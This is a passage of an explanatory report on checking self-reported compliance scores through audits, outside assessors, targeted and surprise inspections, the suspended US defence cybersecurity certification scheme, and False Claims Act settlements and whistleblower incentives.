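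Their solution is to combine the audited and unaudited payments so that the average follows the scoring rule. The operator audits a report of r with probability r. It pays r + 1/4 without an audit and 2s − 3/4 with one. The firm's average payment is then

(1 − r)(r + 1/4) + r(2t − 3/4) = 1/4 + 2rt − r²,

which is the scoring rule plus a quarter. The payment after an audit depends only on the test result. The report affects only the chance of an audit and the payment without one.

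With inexact checks and evenly spread true scores, the operator has to audit half of all reports, and the average payment is 8 points out of 100 too high. With exact checks, the floor rule needed audits of 27 percent of reports and had an average error of 2 points. Each firm's payment also depends heavily on luck. A firm that truthfully reports 0.6 gets 0.85 without an audit and an average of 0.45 with one. That variation might be tolerable for a cash payment, but an operator could hardly publish the results as a rating.

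Meir and colleagues also designed rules with smaller errors, which require heavier penalties, but they have not proved that these rules are the best possible for inexact checks. On the SAT scores, exact checks with no penalty below zero did better than inexact checks with a high maximum penalty. An operator with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from improving the accuracy of its checks than from raising penalties.

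### Random or targeted checks

The floor rule uses only the reported score, but operators often know more about a firm, such as its past violations. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested the value of such knowledge with an environmental regulator in India. They doubled the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits the regulator chose itself.

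The regulator concentrated its inspections on the plants it suspected. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants polluted most.

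The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned some of its inspections at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each of these inspections led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

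Both studies measured harm prevented rather than false reports found, and the two goals can conflict. A factory that truthfully reports many injuries may badly need an inspection even though its report is accurate. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) uses employers' own injury figures to select workplaces for inspection, including those with high or steadily rising rates. An employer can therefore reduce its chance of a visit by leaving injuries out of its report. The floor rule instead concentrates on the reports that look best.

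OSHA deals with this by adding two random samples. One is of workplaces that reported low injury rates, which inspectors visit to check whether the figures are reliable. The other is of employers that failed to send any figures, so that employers can't count on avoiding inspection by not reporting.

Random checks also let an operator estimate how common score inflation is. If auditors visit 100 randomly chosen suppliers and find inflated scores at 25, about a quarter of all suppliers have probably inflated theirs, give or take eight percentage points. If the auditors had chosen the 100 because they looked suspicious, the operator could infer little about the rest. The operator can also use random visits to test its method of targeting, which isn't working if random visits expose false reports as often as targeted ones do. An operator with the budget for 300 audits might therefore choose 200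 suppliers by risk and 100 at random.

### Giving notice of a visit

In May 2020, because of the pandemic, health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video call. They had to schedule these calls in advance, while most other food businesses still received surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) uses this change to measure the effect of advance notice.

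An inspector may miss a dirty floor on a video call, so Makofske first looked at five violations that staff had to test for on camera with a thermometer or chemical test strips. Inspectors found 53 percent fewer of these violations on scheduled calls than on surprise visits to other businesses in the same fortnight. The drop appeared almost entirely in the first video inspection and disappeared when surprise visits resumed. Staff had apparently fixed the problems just before each call and then let them return.

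The video inspections found 39 percent fewer violations overall. At the first surprise visit afterwards, inspectors found 25 percent more violations than before the pandemic, which suggests that kitchens had also relaxed their everyday standards. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) had found a similar effect in Las Vegas, where inspectors often check several food outlets in one casino or shopping mall on the same visit. Outlets did worse when they were inspected first than when they had warning that inspectors were coming.

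A Danish trial found no such effect. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. All the hospitals expected the inspection two days before a scheduled meeting with the inspectors, but the inspectors arrived about three months early at 12 of them. Both groups fully met about 96 percent of the standards, with no statistically significant difference between them.

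The Danish hospitals had little reason to prepare, however, because the inspectors had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect a hospital's accreditation. In Arizona, inspectors' reports appeared online and a kitchen could lose its permit. Advance notice may matter only when a bad result has consequences, although the hospitals may also have had few problems to hide.

The benefit a firm gets from advance notice also depends on what the auditor wants to see. With a week's warning, the pump maker could train its staff or restore a backup for the first time in two years, but it could not produce twelve monthly restore logs without faking them. A customer that needs the technician to be there could announce the date of the visit but wait until arrival to choose which server to restore.

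### Checking reports from a desk

A desk review is cheaper than a visit because the reviewer reads only the report and its supporting documents. AASHE reviews universities' STARS reports this way, but its staff read only about a third of the credits, the separate items that earn points. According to AASHE's *The Collaborative Review & Revision Process*, they concentrate on a published list of credits with high error rates and add at least one chosen at random. AASHE's data accuracy policy also provides for extra checks on high-scoring credits, such as those above the median score. Universities with higher provisional ratings therefore get a more thorough review, much as they do under the floor rule.

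According to AASHE's *Tips for Addressing Review Results*, reviewers find an average of seven to eight credits per report that need revision, and only 1 to 2 percent of reports need no changes. These figures do not measure score inflation, since a credit may need revision because of a broken link or an outdated number that did not affect the score.

A desk reviewer can see that a "yes" has no explanation or that two answers contradict each other, but cannot tell whether a well-documented programme exists. AASHE's *Are STARS Reports reviewed or verified?* therefore describes the reports as self-reported and unverified. Because AASHE publishes the reports, students and staff who know the campus can report errors that a reviewer elsewhere would miss, and they can do so anonymously.

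A university has little to lose if a reviewer finds an exaggerated claim. It normally has about 60 days to supply better evidence, change the answer to "no" or give up the credit, which leaves it with roughly the score an honest report would have earned. If it fears a lower rating, it can still switch to an unscored report and avoid the full review. AASHE can flag an unresolved error in a published report, but it cuts the score or withdraws the report only in serious cases that the university has failed to correct. The review therefore corrects honest mistakes better than it deters deliberate exaggeration.

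The published list of credits helps careful universities check their work, but it also shows dishonest ones where exaggeration is least likely to be noticed. The randomly chosen credits reduce that advantage, though only slightly if there are just one or two in each report. If AASHE counted the errors in the randomly chosen credits separately, it could also estimate how many errors remain in the two-thirds of credits that its staff do not read.

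## Certification by outside assessors

An operator that lacks the staff to check reports can require every firm to hire an outside assessor. The pump manufacturer would pay a private assessor to examine its backups and training records, and its customer would rely on the assessor's certificate. Assessors would then check every report, at little cost to the operator.

But the firm would also become the assessor's client. Suppose two assessors each charge $10,000. One asks to see the backup system's own history and would score the firm at 60. The other accepts the restore log as it stands and would score the firm at 70, which wins the $100,000 contract. The manager has a reason to hire the lenient assessor, and a strict assessor who keeps losing clients this way has a reason to become lenient too.

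### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how much this conflict of interest distorts audits and tested whether different incentives would correct it. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit by a firm they chose and paid. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

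The scheme had formal safeguards. Audit teams needed four qualified members and had to be recertified by the regulator every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly $800. At that price, auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

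The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for two years and left the rest under the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about $480 on average | A central fund, at a fixed $900 in the first year |
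| Who re-checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20% without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 for the least accurate quarter of auditors and $1,050 for the most accurate half |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

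| Readings within the legal limit | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance.

The ordinary audits also showed heavy bunching just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the re-checks found 59 percent. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, the re-checks would have bunched too. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest this was because writing down a reading just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a real one.

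In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old system and the reformed one, in which plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the reformed system, so better auditors are unlikely to explain the improvement.

### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

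The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is because the regulator was much more likely to punish extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases. For readings less than 50 percent over the limit, it did so in under 10 percent. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to be punished even if its audit was honest, so it had little reason to clean up. The pump maker's customer would get a similar result if it collected truthful certificates but bought from every supplier regardless of what they showed.

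A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. It rests on strong assumptions about the harm that pollution does and leaves out some of the plants' costs. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period. About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year under either system.

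### Which change made auditors honest

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody re-checks the readings, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent them. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with occasional re-checks. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

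Two results offer some evidence on individual parts of the reform. Reported pollution under the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system, perhaps because they now thought a re-check could happen anywhere.

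The higher fee alone is an unlikely explanation. Auditors under the reformed system received about $420 more per plant, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to the plant and taking real samples cost the auditors about $520 more. If nobody had checked, an average auditor would therefore have earned more by continuing to make up the readings.

### Who checks the assessor

Under the Gujarat reform, auditors checked the plants and engineering colleges checked the auditors. Shen, Ortmann and Betz (2018) studied a similar arrangement in a laboratory experiment on untruthful self-reporting. An entity reports on itself, an independent third party checks whether the report is truthful, and a representative of the regulator may then check it again. The possibility of this second check gives the third party a reason to do the work properly, which a fee from the reporting entity does not.

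Checking assessors can take far fewer visits than checking firms, because an assessor caught issuing one false certificate can lose the fees from all its clients. Suppose an assessor has 100 clients who pay equal fees, and one of them will leave unless it gets a false certificate. The operator re-checks 2 percent of certificates, always recognises a false one, and bans the assessor for a year if it finds any. If the assessor gives in, it keeps one fee but runs a 2 percent risk of losing 100, an expected loss of two fees, so it does better to refuse. For a pump maker that risks only its $100,000 contract and a fine of the same size, deterrence takes a 50 percent chance of discovery.

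The threat of a ban works less well on an assessor that has built its business on leniency. If all 100 clients came for false certificates, there is an 87 percent chance that a re-check exposes at least one. The assessor then expects to lose 87 fees, but if it had been strict it would have had none of the 100. A ban only takes away what the leniency brought in, so the operator would also need a fine or a much longer ban. It could remove the temptation more directly by assigning assessors to firms, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat, though in 2013 they knew of no market where that was normal practice.

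### What lay behind defence suppliers' scores

The US defence scheme also planned to rely on outside assessors. A perfect score is 110, and each unmet requirement deducts one, three or five points. The deductions can total 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

Because of the weights, suppliers with the same score can have very different weaknesses. A supplier with eleven five-point gaps, the most dangerous kind, and four one-point gaps scores 51. Another with three five-point gaps and 44 one-point gaps also scores 51.

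The Department of Defense also gives each score a level of confidence that depends on who assessed the supplier and how. A supplier's own assessment has low confidence. For medium confidence, government staff review that assessment, read the supplier's security plan and ask questions about it. For high confidence, government assessors also examine the systems and have the supplier demonstrate that its protections work. A medium-confidence assessment, like AASHE's desk review of universities, can fail to detect that a protection exists only in the documents.

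The department had good reason to distrust suppliers' own word. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of contractors whose contracts required them to protect sensitive information, and found that they did not consistently apply the required measures. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and some had not fixed known weaknesses in their networks. The department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a contractor's security before awarding a contract. In 2023 the inspector general reviewed its audits since 2018 and described many of the same weaknesses. It had not chosen the contractors at random, so the audits cannot show how common such failures were among all suppliers.

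### Certification planned and suspended

The department established its certification programme, CMMC, in 2019 and later planned to introduce it in four phases over three years. The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. According to the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suppliers with only basic contract information must check 15 requirements every year and may not postpone any of them. Suppliers that assess themselves against all 110 requirements do so every three years, and their status lapses if an official fails to reaffirm it each year. A contract rule in the Federal Register (2025) requires subcontractors to submit their results and affirmations too.

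The second phase was due on 10 November 2026. It would have required contractors and subcontractors with more sensitive defence information to obtain a certificate from an accredited private assessor.

Suppliers would have hired and paid these assessors themselves, as the plants in Gujarat did under the ordinary system. But auditors in Gujarat competed hard on price, while the 92 authorised assessor firms in the United States had more demand than they could meet. An assessor with a waiting list can fail a client without losing income. The shortage may therefore have protected the quality of certificates while raising their price, and the pressure to be lenient could grow as more assessors enter the market. This is an inference from the Gujarat results, and the defence scheme has not run long enough to test it.

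GAO found that the department depended on private assessors but had not assessed and documented how it would cope if there were too few. Officials replied that the department's leaders could issue waivers. GAO objected that waivers would not fix a shortage and could undermine the programme if used often.

On 13 July 2026, the department suspended the second phase, which was due in four months, and all later milestones. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026), officials were ordered to remove outside certification from contracts on offer, and from existing contracts at the next option period or routine change. Suppliers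 still have to meet the security requirements and assess themselves, and the department still carries out some assessments itself.

### What certification costs

The department estimates that certification by an outside assessor costs a small firm $104,670 over three years, about $22,500 a year more than a self-assessment. This estimate covers the assessment and the preparation for it, but not the work of making the network secure.

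Critics of the programme often quote larger figures that include some of that work. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports the testimony of Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, at a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026. His company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per person, to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes needed to pass. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) mentions an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses over $7 billion.

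The suspension removed only the need for a certificate. A supplier that meets all 110 requirements saves the assessor's fee and some staff time, but one that falsely claims to meet them saves much more because it can also put off the repairs an assessor would have demanded. The suspension therefore most benefits the suppliers with the least accurate scores, though it also helps many honest small firms.

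### The case for and against the pause

MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* (2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, explained the decision by saying that high costs, complicated timelines and a severe shortage of assessors were leading small businesses and new entrants to give up defence contracts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, agreed that there were too few assessors and said the shortage was driving up the price of certification.

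If suppliers leave, the department may lose products it can't get elsewhere. A small firm with a new drone part, for example, may be the only source of it. If a security rule keeps that firm out of the market, the department loses the part with no gain in security. Some of the evidence that suppliers leave comes from reports by the Small Business Administration, a federal agency that represents small firms' interests. It is hard to tell how many of the departing firms could have afforded to protect the information and how many objected only to paying for proof.

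Davies also criticised the programme for relying too much on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since kitchens in Arizona cleaned up just before scheduled video inspections. But a self-assessment every three years, the main check that remains, has the same defect.

The programme's defenders accept that it needs to become cheaper. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, supports changes to reduce unnecessary cost, duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the requirements. It disputes that the programme is bureaucratic, arguing that private firms carry out the assessments in a competitive market. It also has an obvious interest in the return of certification. According to Secureframe's *News updates 2026* (2026), PSC, a trade group for government contractors,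 called on the department "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements". PSC's support carries more weight than the Cyber AB's because its members would have to pay for certification.

Contractors as a whole, however, tend to support the pause. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half supported it. Firms that have to pay for an assessment might well welcome its suspension. Soldiers and others who would suffer most from stolen weapons designs were less likely to write in.

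Some buyers may continue to ask for certificates anyway. Large contractors rely on their subcontractors' security and can set their own conditions. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that performs CMMC assessments. Only 23.3 percent of the large contractors said they were relaxing their certification requirements for subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent had not decided. Among all respondents, 78.2 percent already had a certificate or were still working towards one. The true share could be lower, because firms that have given up on certification may be less likely to answer a survey from a company that sells assessments.

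### What the reform task force proposed

When the department suspended the second phase, it set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. The members came from several parts of the department, the Small Business Administration and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). Davies promised to publish the group's report but declined to name the members. The request for comments covered self-attestation and existing commercial security products as possible ways to simplify compliance.

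Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October. Lattie told the November hearing that, according to the task force, clearer labelling of information by officials had the greatest potential to reduce the number of companies facing certification costs.

The labels determine which suppliers must meet the 110 requirements. If an official marks a whole package of documents as sensitive when only one drawing is, every subcontractor that receives the package has to protect all of it. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the hearing that suppliers of specialised work such as heat treatment need the technical details in engineering drawings, so her company cannot black out the sensitive parts. She asked for accurate labels at the source and a way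 for subcontractors to get a quick government ruling when a label looks wrong.

Clearer labels would also ease the shortage of assessors. If the labels halved the number of suppliers that need certificates, each of the 92 assessor firms would need to complete about 145 assessments a year instead of 290. That is still a heavy load, but more assessors could enter the market in the meantime.

Lattie and another witness proposed that suppliers work on sensitive files inside a secure online environment that someone else runs. A small firm would then have much less to protect on its own computers, and one assessment of the shared environment could replace parts of many separate ones. The environment would not cover everything, because machinists still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

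At the time of the hearing, the pause was still in force. The Pentagon had cancelled the November start date without setting a new one.

### Higher scores and less confidence in them

Defence contractors have become less sure of their own scores just as the department has come to depend on those scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors, commissioned in May 2026 by CyberSheath, which sells them compliance services.

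| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-assessed score | 33 | 51 |
| Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate | 89% | 65% |
| Completely prepared for certification | 1% | 1% |

The suspension cannot have caused the fall in confidence, because the contractors answered two months before it, when they still expected outside assessors to arrive in November. Some may have begun preparing and discovered how much evidence they lacked. A firm that found real gaps should also have lowered its score, but its manager might have put that off while staff tried to fix the gaps.

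The first phase of the programme may also have had an effect. From November 2025, a supplier could lose a contract by reporting too low a score, which made it more tempting to round up. A senior official also had to affirm the result, and a false claim could lead to prosecution. If scores rose because people read the requirements generously, those people would have good reason to doubt their own readings.

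CyberSheath gains when contractors doubt that they can assess themselves, so the wording of the questions and the choice of firms deserve some suspicion. Different firms may also have answered each year. But a drop of 24 percentage points is too large to be due to chance alone in a sample of this size. CyberSheath also published results that help its case less, such as the finding that 77 percent of contractors considered their compliance budgets about right or more than enough. That fits poorly with the claim that costs are prohibitive, although the survey would not have included firms that had already left defence work.

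Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a firm can be certain of a wrong score or, if it is careful, doubt a correct one. In 2025 most contractors were confident in their scores, which averaged 33 when even a conditional pass required 88. Those low scores may have been accurate. The average in 2026 was 51, still well below 88, so the survey is not evidence that most firms were claiming full compliance.

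The department has kept some government-led assessments during the pause. If it used them on a random sample of self-assessed suppliers, it would learn how much the average score of 51 overstates their security, if at all.

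## Penalties, whistleblowers and leniency for admitted errors

While outside certification is suspended, the main legal threat to a defence supplier that overstates its score is the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government. If a contract requires certain protections and the supplier bills for the work without having them in place, the government can argue that each invoice is a false claim. The Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, also makes a supplier liable for a false statement that could influence whether the government pays. A security score can be such a statement, even though it is not itself a demand for money.

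The pump manufacturer could fall under the Act without dealing with the government. If its largest customer builds ships for the Navy and uses government money to buy the pumps, an invoice to that customer can count as a claim.

The Act applies only to people who act "knowingly", which it defines broadly as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. A manager who forges a restore log knows that it is false. A manager who suspects that the last restore was too long ago and decides not to look up the date is deliberately ignorant. A director who signs the report without asking anyone about the backups may be reckless. But a manager who makes an ordinary slip, such as taking "staff" to mean office staff, is not liable, even if the score is wrong as a result.

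A supplier that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a civil penalty for each false claim. The Act sets that penalty at $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. If the pump maker sent 24 monthly invoices, the penalties alone would come to at least $120,000.

The government's loss is hard to measure when the supplier delivered the goods it promised. A pump works just as well if its manufacturer protects the drawings badly, and nobody may ever find out whether a spy copied them. In the cases that follow, the two sides negotiated a figure instead of leaving it to a court.

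### LOGZONE's perfect score

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, managed inventory and facilities for the Navy at a site in Mississippi. In October 2021 it reported a perfect security score of 110. Government assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024, so it had failed requirements worth 280 of the 313 points a supplier can lose. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the company, the Navy had paid it $682,193 under two contracts by March 2025.

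In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, half of it as restitution. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) describes this as a multiplier of two, compared with three at trial. The settlement did not establish that LOGZONE had broken the law, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims as "allegations only". The two scores were 28 months apart, and nobody has published an estimate of what assessors would have found in 2021.

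The payment still gives a way to estimate how strongly such a penalty deters. A self-interested firm reports honestly when the chance of discovery times the loss (p × L) is at least as large as the gain (G). LOGZONE's profit is not public, so this estimate assumes it kept 10 percent of what the Navy paid. G is then $68,219 and L is $507,144, so the payment deters a firm in this position if the chance of discovery is above about 13 percent.

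| Share of the Navy's payments that counts as gain | Gain | Lowest chance of discovery that deters, at the $507,144 settlement | The same, at three times the restitution ($760,716) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $34,110 | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | $68,219 | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | $341,097 | 67% | 45% |
| 100% | $682,193 | Never deters | 90% |

The last row is for a firm that has already paid for its staff and buildings and has no other work for them. Everything the Navy pays is then extra income, and the firm ends up $175,049 ahead even if it is certain to be caught. Most firms probably gain much less, because they have to pay people to do the work.

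These figures leave out other losses. LOGZONE had to pay its own lawyers and cannot charge that cost to its government contracts. Under the settlement, the government can still prosecute the company, pursue individuals or bar the company from future contracts. A bar could cost a firm that depends on government work far more than the settlement. The company may also lose customers.

Other omissions point in the opposite direction. LOGZONE reported its score in 2021 and settled in 2026, and a payment five years away deters less than one due next month. A false score could also help a firm win contracts that a settlement does not cover. However, the Navy awarded LOGZONE's first contract seven months before the company reported its score of 110, so that report cannot have won it. Counting all the Navy's payments as a gain from the false score would therefore overstate the gain.

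Government assessments alone are unlikely to raise the chance of discovery to near 13 percent. By 2024 the Defense Department's assessment centre had checked fewer than one in 200 of the suppliers that would have needed certificates. The centre can improve its odds by choosing suspicious cases, but most false scores will be discovered only if somebody inside the firm reports them.

### A score nobody corrected and a network that did not exist

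MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, later alleged that he had noticed violations within weeks of arriving and that senior executives had repeatedly ignored his warnings. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2025), a consultant hired by the company reported in July 2022 that the score should be −142 and that the company had put only about 22 percent of the requirements in place.

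MORSECORP left the 104 in the government's database. Berich sued in January 2023, and the government served the company with a subpoena in March. In June, almost eleven months after the consultant's report, the company submitted a new score of 57. Its score reached 110 in May 2024.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) points out that no rule expressly required MORSECORP to update its score after an outside assessment. But after the consultant's report, the company could no longer believe its score of 104 was correct, and the government's allegations cover the invoices it sent until February 2023. A supplier that misread the requirements in good faith could end up in the same position if it ignored a consultant's report and kept billing.

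Unlike LOGZONE, MORSECORP admitted the main facts. It paid $4.6 million, twice the restitution. Berich's complaint had potentially put more than $100 million at stake, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*.

Georgia Tech's case was about what its assessment covered. In December 2020 the university and its contracting affiliate reported a score of 98 for the whole campus. The government alleged that the campus had no single computer system that the score could apply to. According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, the score described a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment that would never hold the protected information.

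A laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research for the military allegedly ran without antivirus software until December 2021. The Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* alleges that the university approved this to satisfy the professor in charge. If so, every answer behind the score of 98 could have been correct for the imagined network without giving the government any information about the laboratory's computers. The university's affiliate settled for $875,000 in 2025, again with no finding of liability.

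### Whistleblowers and auditors

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. The government can then take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. According to the Justice Department's *FCA Primer* (2011), a successful whistleblower gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The share can fall to 10 percent or less. The U.S. Code's *Civil actions for false claims* provides for a lower award when a case rests mainly on facts already disclosed by a source such as a government audit. A court can also reduce the award if the whistleblower planned the fraud.

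| | LOGZONE | MORSECORP | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 110 | 104 | 98 |
| Alleged or admitted problem | Government assessors gave it −170 | A consultant gave it −142 | The score fitted no real network |
| Who started the case | Government assessors | The head of security | Two members of the cybersecurity team |
| Payment | $507,144 | $4.6 million | $875,000 |
| Whistleblowers' share | None | $851,000 (18.5%) | $201,250 (23%) |

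Rewards can raise the chance of discovery much faster than audits can. Suppose five people at a firm know about a forged score, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 14 percent, compared with 3 percent if only one person knows. A 14 percent chance is enough to deter a firm like LOGZONE at a 10 percent profit margin. A firm can reduce this risk by telling fewer people, but that is difficult when a score covers 110 requirements and several departments.

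The incentive to report also depends on the size of the contract, because a whistleblower's reward grows with the recovery while the loss from being fired does not. An 18.5 percent share of LOGZONE's settlement would have been about $94,000. For an employee with an even chance of winning, that is worth about $47,000, which is not enough to risk a job worth $50,000. The same chance of Berich's $851,000 is worth more than $425,000. Small suppliers may therefore need audits more than large ones do, although some employees report wrongdoing without thinking about the reward.

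Paying by results can give an employee a reason to wait while false invoices accumulate and the possible reward grows. The Act discourages this by barring anyone else from suing over the same facts once somebody has filed, so an employee who waits may lose the reward to a colleague.

Auditors and whistleblowers also bring different evidence. An assessor can establish that a score is wrong by examining the network, while a head of security who warned the chief executive can show that the company knew. The government needs both kinds of evidence for the Act to apply. MORSECORP's consultant supplied the score needed to support Berich's account.

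Whistleblowers start most False Claims Act cases across all kinds of fraud. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits that year, and the government opened 401 investigations of its own. Whistleblower suits, including those filed in earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

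Those totals need some caution. Health care accounted for $5.7 billion. A newly filed suit may have no merit. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments still under appeal, among them one of $1.6 billion. Cybersecurity settlements came to just over $52 million, less than 1 percent of the total but three times the previous year's amount, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

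LOGZONE's case shows that an audit can also lead directly to a claim. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) warns contractors that government assessments are no longer "merely compliance checkpoints". The risk of a claim should make suppliers more careful about their scores, but it may also make them more guarded with assessors, who learn more when staff talk freely about weaknesses.

The whistleblower system also faces a constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that private people could not sue on the government's behalf under the Act, because nobody had properly appointed them as federal officers. According to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*, an appeals court reversed the ruling on 1 September 2026 but sent two other constitutional arguments back to the lower court. If either succeeded, the government would have to rely much more on its own audits to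 discover violations.

### What a confession should cost

If admitting an error brings the full penalty, a self-interested firm that discovers one in its own score will keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much the penalty must be reduced for such a firm to report the error.

In their basic model, a person gains b from a harmful act. The authority examines people with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a penalty s. The expected penalty is p × s, so people commit the act if b is at least that large. Now the authority offers a fixed penalty r to anyone who confesses. A person who has committed the act will confess if

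r ≤ p × s.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the penalty for those who confess (r) equal to, or slightly below, the probability of being caught (p) times the penalty for those who are caught (s). People who confess then face about the same penalty they could expect on average if they stayed silent, so the offer barely changes their incentive to commit the act. The authority no longer has to look for those who confess.

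Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms have overstated their scores, the penalty is $500,000 and the authority examines 20 percent of firms. An offender that stays silent faces an expected penalty of $100,000. Without leniency, the authority examines 200 firms, catches about 60 offenders and collects $30 million. If it offers to accept $99,000 from any firm that confesses, all 300 should come forward and pay a total of $29.7 million. The authority then examines 20 percent of the other 700 firms, or 140 instead of 200. At $10,000 per examination, it saves $600,000, and it learns about 240 false scores that it would otherwise have missed.

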